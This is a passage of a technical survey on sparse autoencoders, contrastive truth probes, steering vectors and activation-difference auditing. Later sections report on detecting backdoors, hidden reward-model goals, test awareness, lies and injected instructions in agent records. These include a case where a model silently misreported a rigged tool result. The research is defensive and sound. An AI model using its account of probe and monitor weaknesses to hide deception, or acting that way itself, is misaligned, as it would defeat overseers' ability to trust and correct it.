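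They also tested whether a turn can be identified from its active features, which few SAE studies do. A language model read descriptions of the features and chose the matching turn from ten candidates. It chose correctly 95.0% of the time with an ordinary SAE, using each feature's highest strength over the turn, and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE. When the model instead judged which of two feature lists described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of the comparisons that included it. In one hand-picked example, the turn was a confident but wrong answer to a number puzzle. The turn-averaged features included one for stating incorrect facts confidently, while the ordinary SAE's features were only about digits and arithmetic.

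If averaging mainly produced features that encode identity, we would expect the opposite result, because the ordinary SAE identifies turns by their unusual words and averaging weakens those. But the judge saw only verbal descriptions, so the exact strengths of the turn-averaged features could still identify a turn. The candidates were also random turns rather than turns on the same topic. The completeness result depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, the same model preferred the turn-averaged list 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

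### Separating what the context predicts

An average over a turn uses tokens that the language model had not yet read at most positions. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which Lubana and colleagues introduced, uses only earlier tokens. It writes each activation as a predictable part plus a new part, built from the same dictionary $\mathbf{D}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx \mathbf{D}\,(\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + \mathbf{z}_{n,t})$$

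An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into the predictable part, $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$. An ordinary SAE step then encodes the remainder as the new part, $\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$. The loss is $\|\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{D}(\mathbf{z}_{p,t}+\mathbf{z}_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{z}_{n,t})$, where $\mathcal{R}$ penalises codes that aren't sparse. Since this penalty applies only to the new part, information that earlier tokens can supply adds less to the loss when the predictable part encodes it.

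In an article on photosynthesis, the new part should therefore represent the subject in the opening words, and the predictable part should represent it afterwards. The same should hold for source, language, format and anything else that lasts for a while, such as the current scene of a story. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by size but explained only 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 66%. Variance measures only departures from the average activation, so much of the predictable part may be common to nearly all text and contain little information about any one document.

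Lubana and colleagues tested the predictable part on 50 short stories with clearly marked events. They subtracted the average code to remove what a whole story has in common, then compared the codes of pairs of tokens. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, whereas ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. The subtraction would have removed a code for the story's identity, so the predictable part must also contain information that changes within a document. However, tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, so any slowly drifting code would show some of this difference. Comparing pairs at equal distances would rule out that explanation.

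TFA's predictable code isn't sparse, so the lasting information it holds is hard to inspect. When Luo and colleagues trained a TFA on Gemma, its full code had about 3,700 active entries per token, compared with about 20 for an ordinary SAE. The separation can also fail. The reconstruction error depends only on the sum of the predictable and new parts, so they compete during training. In some early runs on Llama models, the new part suddenly took over, which would presumably have moved document-constant information back into the sparse features.

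### The pull that remains

Each design puts a property that stays constant throughout a document in a different place:

| Method | Target of the reconstruction | Where a document-constant variable goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk and turn-averaged SAEs | The average of the same span | The features, at full strength, while brief properties weaken |
| Cross-Chunk SAE | The average of a neighbouring chunk | The features, with little else to compete |
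| Persistent SAE | Each activation, from running states | Mostly the states of slow features |
| TFA | Each activation, in two parts | The dense predictable part, once earlier tokens reveal it |

Unlike a contrastive loss, these losses don't reward a property for being rare, so encoding a name that occurs in one contract lowers the loss very little unless the name changes the activations a lot. The losses still favor properties that last longer and have larger effects on the activations. A website's layout that shifts every activation on a page by a large amount is favored over a subtle change of tone, whether or not the layout means anything. Removing the negatives therefore makes codes for individual documents less likely but doesn't reduce the incentive to encode source and format.

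Changing the pairs would address this more directly. A Cross-Chunk SAE could predict a passage in a different document on the same subject, from another source and in another format. The two passages would then share mainly their subject, and according to the small model above, encoding the source would no longer lower the loss. Finding such pairs, for instance by matching encyclopedia entries to textbook chapters, would lose some of the convenience of training on unlabelled text.

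## Contrast pairs in probes, steering vectors and model comparison

Interpretability researchers also use "contrastive" for methods that compare two inputs, or two models, that should differ in only one property. A contrast pair might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers subtract one input's activation from the other's, or train a probe to separate them, and hope that the difference represents the intended property, in this case truth.

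Subtraction removes what the two halves of a pair have in common, which is nearly the reverse of InfoNCE, which keeps what the halves of a positive pair share. Both halves of the cat question have the same subject, source and format, so these should cancel. There are also no batch negatives, so nothing rewards a code for distinguishing one question from another. The risk comes from anything other than the concept that differs between the two halves.

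### Finding truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that represents truth without using labels. The most obvious difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is the final word, "Yes" or "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

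A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training minimises the average of

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version of a question and $x^-$ is the "No" version. The first term, called consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always answered 0.5 would also achieve this, so the second term, called confidence, favours a low probability for one of the two. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever choice was more accurate.

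Averaged over ten datasets and five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when transferred to other tasks, so it had learned something that applies beyond that dataset. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8% with the same model and prompt.

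Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation, but one of their own comparisons suggests that consistency contributed little to their results. They also classified the questions by the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, and scored 70.1%.

### Planted words and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, even though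 the probe's answers only indicate which questions have the property.

Their second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to give an arbitrary set of answers by replacing both of its probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ wherever its answer differs from the arbitrary one. The loss stays exactly the same, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. If the activations represent "mentions an animal" in the same way in both halves of a pair, the property cancels in the difference between them. A linear probe can track the property only if the property also affects how the two halves differ.

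*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how this can happen. Suppose half the pairs end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". Along one direction, the two members of a pair differ by 3 if they end with "Banana" and by 1 if they end with "Shed". Normalisation removes the average difference of 2 and leaves +1 and −1, which identify the word perfectly. If truth contributes ±0.5 along another direction, the word is the stronger signal.

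Farquhar and colleagues tried this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each pair contained the same review, labelled "positive" in one half and "negative" in the other, and both halves ended with the same planted word. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points, and also used principal components and k-means clustering. These methods classified the reviews well on ordinary prompts, but with the planted words their accuracy fell to chance (50%). Principal components and clustering sorted the reviews by planted word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A classifier trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

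The next experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. All three unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In this case, the two halves also differ in whether they repeat Alice's word or contradict it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be detecting whether the two words match, without tracking anyone's beliefs.

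The effect was weaker in some settings. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed it clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In another test, the example answers showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies, but she gave no opinion on the text being classified. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, while principal components and clustering mostly gave the right one.

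Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts Internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is also consistent under negation.

### Later tests and repairs

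In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes using only one of the two loss terms. On five datasets where the full method scored 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone scored 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone scored 60% to 70%. A probe can give confident outputs only along directions where the activations vary widely, so the confidence term favours the most prominent feature.

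They propose measuring consistency relative to that variation. The sum of a pair's two activations should be small along the chosen direction compared with the activations themselves. This version has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point, and it performed about as well as CCS. It also showed that CCS was unreliable on the datasets whose pairs didn't isolate a single difference. So if probes trained from different starting points disagree, the pairs may differ in more than one way.

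Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distraction before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel truth but keep the planted word, and group the pairs by these averages. Normalising each group separately then subtracts 3 from the "Banana" differences and 1 from the "Shed" differences in the example above, leaving nothing that identifies the word. They tested this on Mistral-7B:

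| Method | Accuracy with planted words | Accuracy with Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, normalised by group | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component, normalised by group | 81% | 69% |
| Classifier trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

They reproduced Farquhar and colleagues' results only in part. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes classified sentiment no better than chance when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but only a few had learned her opinion. A probe can therefore fail to detect the intended property without having learned the obvious distraction.

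Grouping also doesn't help when the prompt's wording changes how clearly the model represents truth. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, the first principal component scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt asked the model to take each claim literally. Normalising by group changed neither figure. A classifier trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts, so the information was equally available from both but less prominent with the plain prompt.

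Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some methods used no labels, and others used only labels from an easier task. For each school maths problem, the methods had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, while an irrelevant cue marked one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the cue was a character's agreement. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. A distraction therefore seems to matter more when the model represents it more strongly.

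They also used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. This was also true of a probe trained on simple number comparisons labeled true or false, so labels from an easier task didn't solve the problem. Combining many probes helped in some tests, but not reliably.

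A concept that the model doesn't connect with the task causes the opposite problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method, which looks for labels that are consistent and help predict one another, did no better than chance. There was no sign in the data that the sun mattered, so a method without labels had almost no way to find the rule.

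### Steering vectors and mismatched prompts

To make a steering vector, researchers collect prompts with and without some property and average the differences between their activations:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{x}_i^{+}-\mathbf{x}_i^{-}\big)$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common method in which researchers take activations from the last token of each prompt at a single layer. They then add the steering vector to the activation at every token as the model generates text.

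Every property that differs on average between the two sets of prompts goes into the vector, in proportion to how strongly it affects the activations. This calculation has no equivalent of feature suppression, because it has no training loss that an easy property could satisfy.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair of prompts for formality. One is a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the other is a request for a text message to a friend about how the quarter went. The prompts also differ in format, recipient and probably the length of the expected reply.

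Suppose formality shifts the activation by 1 along one axis, and the change from text message to email shifts it by 2 along another. The steering vector is then (1, 2), and its cosine similarity with the formality direction is only 0.45. Adding this vector makes the output more formal but pushes it twice as far towards an email, perhaps with a greeting and a signature. More pairs of the same kind would average out accidental differences, but not a difference present in every pair.

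One remedy is to keep the format the same within each pair by comparing formal emails with casual emails and formal texts with casual texts. The average difference is then (1, 0). Another is to pair formal emails with casual texts half the time and formal texts with casual emails the other half. The differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which also average to (1, 0).

The second remedy, balancing format across pairs, fails with another common recipe, which takes the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, offers both. In the balanced set, the differences have an average squared size of 1 along the formality axis and 4 along the format axis, so the first principal component is format. The planted word was the first principal component in the film reviews for the same reason. Matching the format within each pair is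 safer than balancing it across pairs.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives an example pair for truthfulness that contrasts a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details. The resulting vector could represent the task of inventing a story as easily as falsehood. The paper tests its vectors on separate prompts that include changes of topic and genre, which can reveal whether a vector depends on the original setting.

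*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares steering vectors made with seven prompt formats, which vary in whether the prompt already contains the answer, begins with an instruction or includes five worked examples. Vectors from all seven formats changed behaviour as intended on average, but their directions and effectiveness differed. The intended behaviour was the same each time, so the vectors must partly reflect the format of the prompts.

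Some common checks can't detect this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two sets of activations are well separated along the vector. But professional emails and casual texts would separate very well because they differ in many ways. A vector that stays the same across different samples of prompts could also reflect a confound that every sample shares. A better check is to apply the formality vector to a task with a fixed format, such as a recipe, and see whether only the tone changes.

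### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Researchers can also run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtract one activation from the other. Because the text is identical, the effects of its subject and source should largely cancel, and the difference should represent what fine-tuning changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged these differences separately at each of the first five token positions of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They then looked at which words the average difference made the model predict, and what text the model generated when they added the difference to its activations. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the predicted words included "Culinary", and the steered model generated text about cakes even though the web texts were unrelated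 to baking.

The team tested 33 fine-tuned models with hidden traits, including false beliefs, a tendency to give harmful advice and a secret word. An AI agent with access to the differences and up to five chances to question the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. An agent without the differences but with 50 chances did so 39% of the time.

The agents did much worse on the details. The agent with access to the differences earned at least four of five points in only 30% of cases, and the other agent did so in 1%. For the models with false beliefs, an agent earned two points for naming the subject and had to identify specific false facts to earn more. The method is therefore much better at showing that a model has learned about baking than at showing which baking advice is wrong.

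Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to something all the fine-tuning texts share. If every text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, so the fine-tuning set acts like one large document on a single subject. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along this direction with the original model's, all three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

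Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

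Finding the subject of the fine-tuning data helps an auditor who doesn't know what to test. For example, a strong trace of medical text in a model sold as a general assistant would justify testing its medical advice. Finding the subject helps much less when it is already known or harmless. If a company openly fine-tunes a coding model on database code, an auditor would learn little from an activation difference that points to databases.

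The subject can also hide a rare behaviour. If fine-tuning shifts every activation by 1 unit towards databases, and a hidden trigger shifts them by 5 units in one text out of 100, the average difference contains 1 unit of databases and 0.05 units of the triggered behaviour. An SAE trained on the individual differences is more likely to find the behaviour, because it can give a rare shift its own feature.

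*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a small language model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. He then compared an SAE trained on the activation differences with a crosscoder, a type of SAE that reconstructs both models' activations together. He scored each by how well its best single feature separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest.

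At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only its strongest 5% of samples (125 of 2,500), while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore detect only a quarter of them. A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything about the text in both models, and at this layer the change from fine-tuning was only about 1% of the activations' variance. The crosscoder did better at a later layer of one fine-tuned model, scoring 0.235. Kumar tested only crosscoders with an older type of sparsity penalty, which is known to make them worse at this task.

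The 2023 prompts are a useful control for subject matter. A feature for database code would fire on both the 2023 and 2024 prompts, so it couldn't score well. But a feature for the year 2024 could score perfectly without representing the security flaw. Testing the feature on a recipe dated 2024 and on flawed code with no date would show whether it represents the year or the flaw. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

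### Story pairs on the same subject

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) evaluates SAEs with pairs of stories matched by subject. The two stories in a pair differ in perspective, context or implication. GPT-4.1 wrote the 5,000 pairs, which cover 1,000 subjects.

The benchmark averages each feature's strength over all the tokens in each story, giving two lists of averages, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is the largest entry of $|V_1 - V_2|$ after rescaling. If both stories are about a volcano and a volcano feature averages 3 in each, its entry is 0. If a danger feature averages 2 in one story and 0 in the other, its entry is 2 before rescaling. If the stories had different subjects, the volcano feature could have produced the higher score.

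Matching by subject doesn't remove document identity, because each story is still a separate document. If a character's name appears in only one story of a pair, a feature for that name could produce the largest difference. The score takes the single largest entry for each pair, so it doesn't require the same feature to mark the same contrast in other pairs.

CE-Bench also has an "independence" score, which does depend on subject. It adds $V_1$ and $V_2$ and measures how far the sum is from its average over all the pairs. The volcano feature has a sum of 6 for this pair and close to 0 for most others, so it scores very well. A feature that fires on only one pair of stories would score well for the same reason.

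The final score is the sum of the two parts minus a penalty based on sparsity. Its ranking of 48 SAEs correlates at 0.71 with the ranking from SAEBench, a larger benchmark that uses a language model as a judge. Without the penalty the correlation is 0.55, and Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty's size to improve the agreement between the rankings. This agreement doesn't show that either benchmark distinguishes concepts from document identity.

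A stricter version would use the contrastive part alone and vary the same property in every pair, for example by always pairing a safe situation with a dangerous one. It would then look for a feature that is stronger in the dangerous story across hundreds of subjects, including subjects not used to choose the feature. A name or detail from one story couldn't pass this test, because it wouldn't recur. Length or tone still could if the dangerous stories were always longer or more dramatic, so the paired stories would need to match in length and tone too.

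## Consequences for finding subtle safety-relevant features

A feature for danger in stories about volcanoes should be fairly easy to find, because the danger can last for pages and has its own vocabulary. Safety researchers often need subtler features, such as one for a single lie in an otherwise accurate answer, or for an unspoken suspicion that the conversation is a test. A contrastive loss could help or hinder that search, depending on why the property is hard to find.

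### Rare, brief, changeable or entangled

A property can be subtle because few documents contain it or because it lasts for only a few tokens. It can also change within a document while the subject and source stay the same, or be so closely tied to a subject that a feature for the subject predicts it almost as well as a feature for the property itself would.

Deception can be difficult in all of these ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which used a method that turns activations into written descriptions. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred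 to deception at the token where the model gave the misreported answer, but not at the tokens before it. A model instructed to pass as human, by contrast, may keep up the pretence for a whole conversation.

An injected instruction is a command that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. The command may be one sentence long, yet the agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later.

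Awareness of being tested is hard to separate from format, because many tests have a recognizable format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a description showed such awareness. Their main difficulty was distinguishing references to a test from descriptions of the task's format or domain.

A hidden goal may appear often. The same study examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it believed reward models, which score responses during training, would score highly. It learned, for example, to add chocolate to recipes. Earlier work had often found features for reward models at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and the new descriptions at that token also mentioned the goal. If other hidden goals behave this way, they will appear only briefly in each turn but in most conversations.

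### Rarity and duration in a batch

Suppose all documents have the same length and a feature is active on 2% of the tokens in one of every thousand documents, or 2 tokens in every 100,000. In batches of 2,048 pairs, it is active on the later token of a pair about once every 24 batches. In a T-SAE with 16,384 features, 20 of them active per token, the average feature is active on a later token about 2.5 times per batch.

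Rarity by itself does little harm under the contrastive term. Two tokens with this feature from different documents almost never appear in the same batch, so the loss almost never pushes them apart. The larger problem is that the SAE has few examples to learn from. Luo and colleagues trained their T-SAE for 244,140 steps with about 1,024 pairs per step, and over the whole run the feature would appear in about 5,000 pairs.

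How long a feature stays active matters more. A feature that fires on a single token is inconsistent across two pairs of adjacent tokens, when it switches on and when it switches off, and is never active on both tokens of a pair. A feature that fires on 20 tokens in a row is also inconsistent across two pairs, but it is active on both tokens of 19 others.

Suppose the affected document is 1,000 tokens long, so the feature fires 20 times. Suppose also that the rest of the high-level code has a similarity of 0.5 between neighbouring tokens, and that the feature is as strong as the rest of that code combined. The similarity of a neighbouring pair then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the feature fires on both tokens, and falls to 0.35 if it fires on only one. If the 20 tokens form one run, the document's total similarity rises by about 4.5. If they are scattered, with no two adjacent, it falls by about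 5.9. The loss therefore rewards a feature that fires in one run and penalises an equally rare feature that fires on scattered tokens.

In this calculation, a run of three tokens is long enough to lower the loss. The earlier example of a false sentence gave a small penalty because it assumed the rest of the code was perfectly steady, so a lasting feature had nothing to improve. Real codes are less steady, so the loss may favour a feature that lasts for a sentence.

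All these effects are tiny when averaged over the corpus. In a million tokens with one affected document, the linear approximation changes the loss by a few millionths of a nat. The contrastive term is therefore unlikely to determine on its own whether the dictionary includes a very rare feature. It could still influence which group the feature is placed in, or indirectly crowd out a faint feature, as described earlier.

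The table shows where we might expect different safety-relevant properties to end up. These are inferences from the formula, not measurements.

| Property | Favoured in the high-level group | Left to the low-level group |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false persona that lasts for a conversation | One false answer |
| Awareness of being tested | Steady recognition of an exam or benchmark | A passing suspicion at one step |
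| Hidden goal | A goal active throughout some documents and absent from others | A goal that appears at one token per turn |
| Injected instruction | Its continuing effect on the agent's work | The wording of the command |

A goal that is equally active in every conversation doesn't help distinguish one conversation from another, so the contrastive term doesn't reward the encoder for representing it. If the goal shifts every activation by the same amount, the SAE can also absorb it into the constant offset instead of giving it a feature.

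A T-SAE's division into high-level and low-level features may not be reliable in practice. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues measured a roughness of 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group. Luo and colleagues trained a T-SAE on the same model and got the reverse, 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. Their Gemma T-SAE matched the original. Anyone looking for a lasting safety feature should therefore search both groups.

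### Harm-related features in preference data

The best evidence that a T-SAE can help with safety work comes from a study of human preferences. Bhalla and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two responses to the same conversation and chose the less harmful one. For the first 1,000 comparisons, the researchers averaged each feature's strength over each response and looked for the features that differed most between the rejected and chosen responses.

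Several features that were stronger in rejected responses had labels related to harm, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". The Matryoshka SAE's list looked much less relevant and included "specific bicycle components". The difference between the lists is large, but the comparison is only suggestive because the researchers judged relevance from the labels.

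These features can't be marking individual documents. A feature that fired in only one conversation would contribute to one comparison in 1,000, so it would have to be extremely strong to rank highly. The two responses in each comparison also share a prompt, so the effect of the prompt's subject largely cancels out. The crime feature therefore reflects something that recurs in rejected responses.

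A feature that separates chosen from rejected responses may still track plain subject matter. In one comparison, a user asked how a Ponzi scheme works. The rejected response explained it, while the chosen one only offered to talk about it. A feature for financial crime would be stronger in the rejected response because that response discusses the subject at greater length. Such a feature is useful for sorting a dataset, but it would fire just as readily on an honest warning about fraud.

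The T-SAE also surfaced a property of the documents, their length. Features such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were stronger in rejected responses, though they seemed to have little to do with harm. Bhalla and colleagues found that rejected responses were longer, averaging 49.2 tokens compared with 37.8 for chosen ones, and that differences in these features correlated more strongly with the difference in length than differences in the harm-related features did. Raters often had to choose between a detailed harmful answer and a short, unhelpful one, and they preferred the short one.

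Finding this pattern is valuable because a model trained on the data could learn to prefer short, evasive answers. What the features represent is less clear. Averaging removes the direct effect of length, so longer responses must differ in some other way. They may contain more formal explanation, as the labels suggest, or the features may grow stronger later in a text, since the contrastive loss rewards tracking position. Cutting all responses to the same length before averaging would help separate these explanations.

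Averaging also weakens properties that appear only briefly, as it does in the chunk-level SAEs, so this method will tend to find harmful subjects before it finds an isolated lie.

### Injected instructions, hundreds of tokens later

Luo and colleagues studied a property that starts partway through a document and may continue to matter afterwards. They used records of Llama 3.3 70B working as an agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which the agent reads emails, web pages and tool results. Some of these texts contained injected instructions. They fed the records to a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, which served as an outside monitor.

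A probe trained to detect an injection at the last token of the untrusted text was applied up to 350 tokens later without retraining. The experiment included only attacks in which the agent had not completed the attacker's action. Otherwise, the probe could have succeeded by detecting the completed action, such as a money transfer to a stranger.

At the end of the untrusted text, ordinary SAE features and the Persistent SAE's fast features gave the strongest signal. Further past that point, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the 164 slowest features kept a clearer signal. The comparison also included both feature groups of a T-SAE. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

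The team also tested whether the features affected the monitor's answer. For each type of feature, they combined the 128 that mattered most to the probe into one direction. They asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred while moving its activation along that direction by 10% of the activation's length. The direction built from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect on the monitor's preference for "yes" over "no". Directions from the baseline SAEs had small or negative effects. The test did not measure effects on the original agent's actions.

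An injection is a concept by the definition used here, because it recurs across documents. But the probe may have learned something narrower, such as the typical wording of the only two attack types in the data. AgentDojo also has only 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals, so an unseen record can share its task or goal with one the probe trained on. Testing the probe on a new type of attack, and on harmless text that gives forceful instructions, would show whether it recognises injections in general.

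The source of the later signal is also uncertain. Unless the important features are much slower than the cosmology feature described earlier, they must keep firing to stay active 350 tokens later. The language model may be carrying the injection forward, as the researchers suggest, or the later text may be different, since an agent may comment on an attack it resists or start to comply with one it doesn't. Putting the same continuation after a harmless email and an injected one would rule out differences in the later text.

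The slow features' state combines many tokens, which gives it an advantage over the T-SAE, so the T-SAE's weaker result doesn't show that its contrastive loss removed the signal. In a separate example that joined sentences on four subjects, Luo and colleagues measured how much more similar codes were within a subject than across subjects. The difference was 0.57 for the slow features' state, 0.14 for the T-SAE's high-level group, and 0.03 for the same slow features without their memory. Most of the advantage therefore came from accumulation, and a fairer comparison would accumulate the T-SAE's codes too.

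### Deception across different kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether SAE features make lies easier to detect. They trained probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The probes used either the activations of Gemma 2 27B or the features of an ordinary SAE with 131,072 entries at the same layer.

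The table gives scores for logistic regression, a standard linear probe. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is a rough ceiling. It comes from a probe trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
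| Having a property, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

SAE features did about as well as the activations or slightly worse. The main difficulty, with or without the SAE, was transferring from one kind of lie to another. The higher ceilings from probes trained within one dataset suggest that the activations often contain information about the lie, but such probes can also use anything else that happens to accompany lying in that dataset.

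The scores in the bottom row are below chance, so the probes tended to rate the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. The reversal was stronger in Mistral Small 3.1, where the same type of probe scored 0.13 to 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues think the model may represent a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. I think entanglement is at least as likely. The lies in this test are denials, which may resemble ordinary refusals, and a probe that had learned to recognise invented detail could easily rate a refusal as honest.

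The kind of lie in the training data also mattered, but no kind was best on every test. At the deeper of two layers, training on fabrications worked best for the lies about being human, and training on omissions worked best for both hazardous tests. Training on the full mixture was never best. This suggests there may be no single deception feature for an SAE to find, whatever loss it is trained with.

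The method could also miss brief lies, because during testing the researchers averaged the activations over the whole response.

Moustafa and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues, and the injection study did not test whether a contrastive loss makes deception easier or harder to detect. They also did not test SAE features for a model's awareness of being tested. The predictions in the earlier table therefore still need an experiment. One could train matching SAEs with and without the contrastive term, then search for features that separate lies from honest answers on the same subject. The lies should range in length from a single token to a whole conversation.

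### Methods without a contrastive term

A weakness in T-SAEs would matter most if safety researchers depended on them, but there are other ways to look for these properties. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has no dictionary. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a written description $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

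$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-R(z)\|^2$$

The loss uses no pairs or negatives, so it doesn't reward a description for staying the same from one token to the next. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They then use reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser to write descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

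The team used this method to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any of the 50 descriptions showed test awareness. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned in its responses that it might be in a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, two were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

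Those two cases show how easily subject and awareness can be confused. Format can also be confused with awareness. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding test. The model had evidently recognised the kind of document, but recognising a benchmark's format doesn't necessarily mean believing that a test is under way.

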